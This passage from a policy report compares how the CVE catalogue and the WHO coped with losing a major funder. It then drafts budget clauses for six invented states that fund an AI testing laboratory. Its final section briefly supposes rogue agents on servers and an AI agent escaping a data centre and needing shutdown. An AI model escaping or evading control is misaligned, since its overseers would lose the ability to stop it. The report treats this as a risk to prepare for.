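In *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, CISA's Hartman denied that funding was ever the problem and said the agency had resolved a "contract administration issue" before the contract lapsed. But people close to the programme told KrebsOnSecurity that its budget had been left to the last minute in the past. Even if Hartman is right, foreign governments were relying on one agency to administer the contract and had no way to check whether it was in order.

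The US government nearly stopped funding the CVE catalogue of software flaws, then stepped in to keep it running. Several CVE board members announced a foundation to end the catalogue's reliance on a single government, and the EU's cybersecurity agency has since launched its own system for identifying flaws. A private company, VulnCheck, reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the catalogue faltered. These measures gave users some backup, but none shared the cost of the existing catalogue. CISA said in September 2025 that it was evaluating ways to diversify the funding.

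By January 2026, the immediate danger had passed. Minutes of the CVE Board (2026) record that there would be no "funding cliff" when the extension ran out in March. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) cites sources who said the catalogue had moved from discretionary funding to a protected line in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a board member, said it had previously competed for leftover money. The protected line does for the catalogue what a core budget would do for the six states. But the sum is secret, and MITRE has repeatedly refused to show a board member the contract, so outsiders still can't tell when the next deadline falls.

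The CVE programme's workload is growing, partly because AI helps people find flaws. The programme had published more than 67,000 new records in 2026 by mid-September (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). CISA's plan to improve the quality of these records lists possible measures but sets no deadlines, as a security consultant pointed out in ITPro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*. A proposal in Congress would give the programme a firmer legal basis, but officials warn that rigid rules could make it harder to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). A default budget for AI testing would carry the same risk.

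### The WHO after the United States left

The United States supplied nearly a fifth of the World Health Organization's budget. When it joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided it met its financial obligations for that fiscal year. President Trump gave notice in January 2025, and the notice period ended in January 2026. By then the United States had not paid its 2024 or 2025 dues, about $260 million in total, according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (2026).

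The notice period gave the WHO time to plan, but it did not keep the money coming. The United States froze much of its foreign aid in 2025, and the WHO's funding gap reached roughly $600 million by the end of the year (Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization*). The US arrears were still unpaid in May 2026.

The WHO cut its base budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, according to *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign press reports. The WHO expected its staff to shrink by 22%, from 9,401 in January 2025 to 7,360 by June 2026. Some programmes relied on the United States far more than the average. It had provided about a third of the WHO's emergency funding, half of its tuberculosis funding and 75% of its money for HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases. A contributor that provides a fifth of the whole budget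 can therefore still cause a programme to collapse by leaving.

China promised the WHO an additional $500 million over five years, and Switzerland, which hosts the WHO's headquarters, promised $80 million over four. If both pay evenly, they will contribute about $120 million a year together. 林 reported in October 2026 that, 17 months after the pledge, nobody had found a record of China's payments. A second-hand press report is weak evidence that China has paid nothing, but either way the six states should count a replacement pledge only when the cash arrives. The American withdrawal also made a private charity, the Gates Foundation, the WHO's largest single funder, a position that worried critics when a government held it.

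Other major donors, including Germany and Britain, cut their support at the same time, which added to the pressure, according to Swissinfo. Their own budget priorities may explain most of these cuts, but the timing is a good reason to test B's and C's arrears together with A's exit, as the group did above, since donors often face the same recession or war.

The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said in February 2026 that the organisation had reached "a position of stability". In May he projected that 90% of the reduced base budget was funded. That is about $3.8 billion, or 71% of the $5.3 billion originally planned. Tedros wants membership fees to cover half the budget eventually, which would make the organisation less dependent on a few voluntary donors.

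The catalogue was far more exposed to the loss of a funder than the WHO was. It relied on one government for all its funding and had a day's public warning before its work would have stopped. The WHO lost a fifth of its budget over a year or more and cut a fifth of its staff, but kept operating. The cases also differ in other ways, since one involves a contract and the other a large treaty organisation.

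### Clauses for the draft

The wording below is for the six invented states. It sets rules for money they have already paid in, but doesn't oblige any of them to contribute.

| Clause | Sample wording | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Core budget | The group pays for the duty team and the most urgent tests before anything else. This core costs $55 million a year. | The laboratory postpones core tests while optional projects continue. |
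| Cap | No state's share exceeds 35% of the budget. If the largest contributor leaves, the others' shares must still cover the core. | One state supplies more than 35% of the cash received. |
| Reserve rule | The reserve may cover a gap in the core once in three years. At least $7.5 million stays available for incidents, and the group asks states to refill the rest within a year. | The reserve starts two years in a row below $15 million. |
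| Notice period | A state that wants to leave gives 12 months' notice and keeps contributing until then. If it stops sooner, the group keeps its deposit. | A state misses a payment without explaining when it will pay. |
| Default budget | If the states have not approved a plan by 1 December, the core plan and its shares continue for a year, adjusted for inflation. All members but one can approve more. | The group uses the default two years in a row. |
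| Review date | Finance ministries review the shares every three years. If they can't agree, the old shares apply only to the core, for at most two more years. | The review date passes without a meeting. |
| Limits on earmarking | A state may earmark a gift only after paying its share of the core. No state supplies more than half of a programme's money. | A programme would close if one named donor left. |

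With the $7.5 million floor in the reserve rule, the group could use only $7.5 million to cover the $11.1 million gap in the second failure. It would have to find the other $3.6 million by cancelling roughly one full evaluation, but could still advance the $7 million needed for an incident like the one in the hospital. Losing one evaluation is serious, though less dangerous than having no money during an attack.

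A notice period is weak without a deposit. The United States had accepted a duty to pay its final year's dues to the WHO and still had not paid them, so a voluntary promise would hardly bind A. The six could each deposit half a year's share of the core when they join, and get it back if they leave with proper notice. A's deposit would be $9.6 million, about what the duty team costs for a year. But the group would have to raise $27.5 million in deposits at the start, on top of the first year's budget and any set-up costs. A finance ministry that finds this too much could offer a smaller deposit, though it would cover that state's share for less time if the state left without notice.

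The review and the default budget can conflict. The group had considered letting its shares expire after three years to reassure treasury lawyers. Under that rule, D could wait for them to expire and refuse to renew them, leaving no shares for dividing the default budget. The two-year extension prevents this without making the old shares permanent. It also gives the other states time to form a smaller arrangement if D still won't agree.

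Someone outside the finance ministries should check every quarter for the signs in the last column. The secretariat could publish the cash received, the size of the reserve and the end date of every major contract. It should compare income with the original budget as well as the current one, because a group can reach 100% of its current budget by planning less work. If MITRE's users had been able to see the contract's end date and renewal status, they would have had months to ask questions instead of a day.

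### What no clause can repair

Even a well-drafted cap can't protect a group this small if two large contributors leave. If B followed A out, C to F would have $38.9 million between them, well short of what the core costs. They could recruit more members or decide now which parts of the core they would give up, but better drafting would not cover the shortage or make a parliament vote for money it doesn't want to spend.

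Money also can't replace the cooperation of A, where companies build most of the group's models. After A leaves, the five can still test models that anyone can use or download, keep the duty team running and remove rogue agents from their own servers. But they can examine an unreleased model from A only if its developer agrees and A's government doesn't forbid it. If an agent escapes from a data centre in A, only A's authorities can order the company to shut it down.

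The real agreements already have this weakness, because neither the United States nor China signed the Call for Control or the Paris Declaration. Contracts with companies can partly make up for an absent government, but the Dutch list of Paris signatories includes no Chinese developer. A group without either host state would be wise to assume that it will often learn about a dangerous model only after release, and to spend more on the duty team and less on tests it may not be allowed to run.

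After A leaves, the five should keep its emergency contact on their warning list and invite its responders to exercises. Both measures cost little and may be the fastest way to reach someone who can switch the system off.
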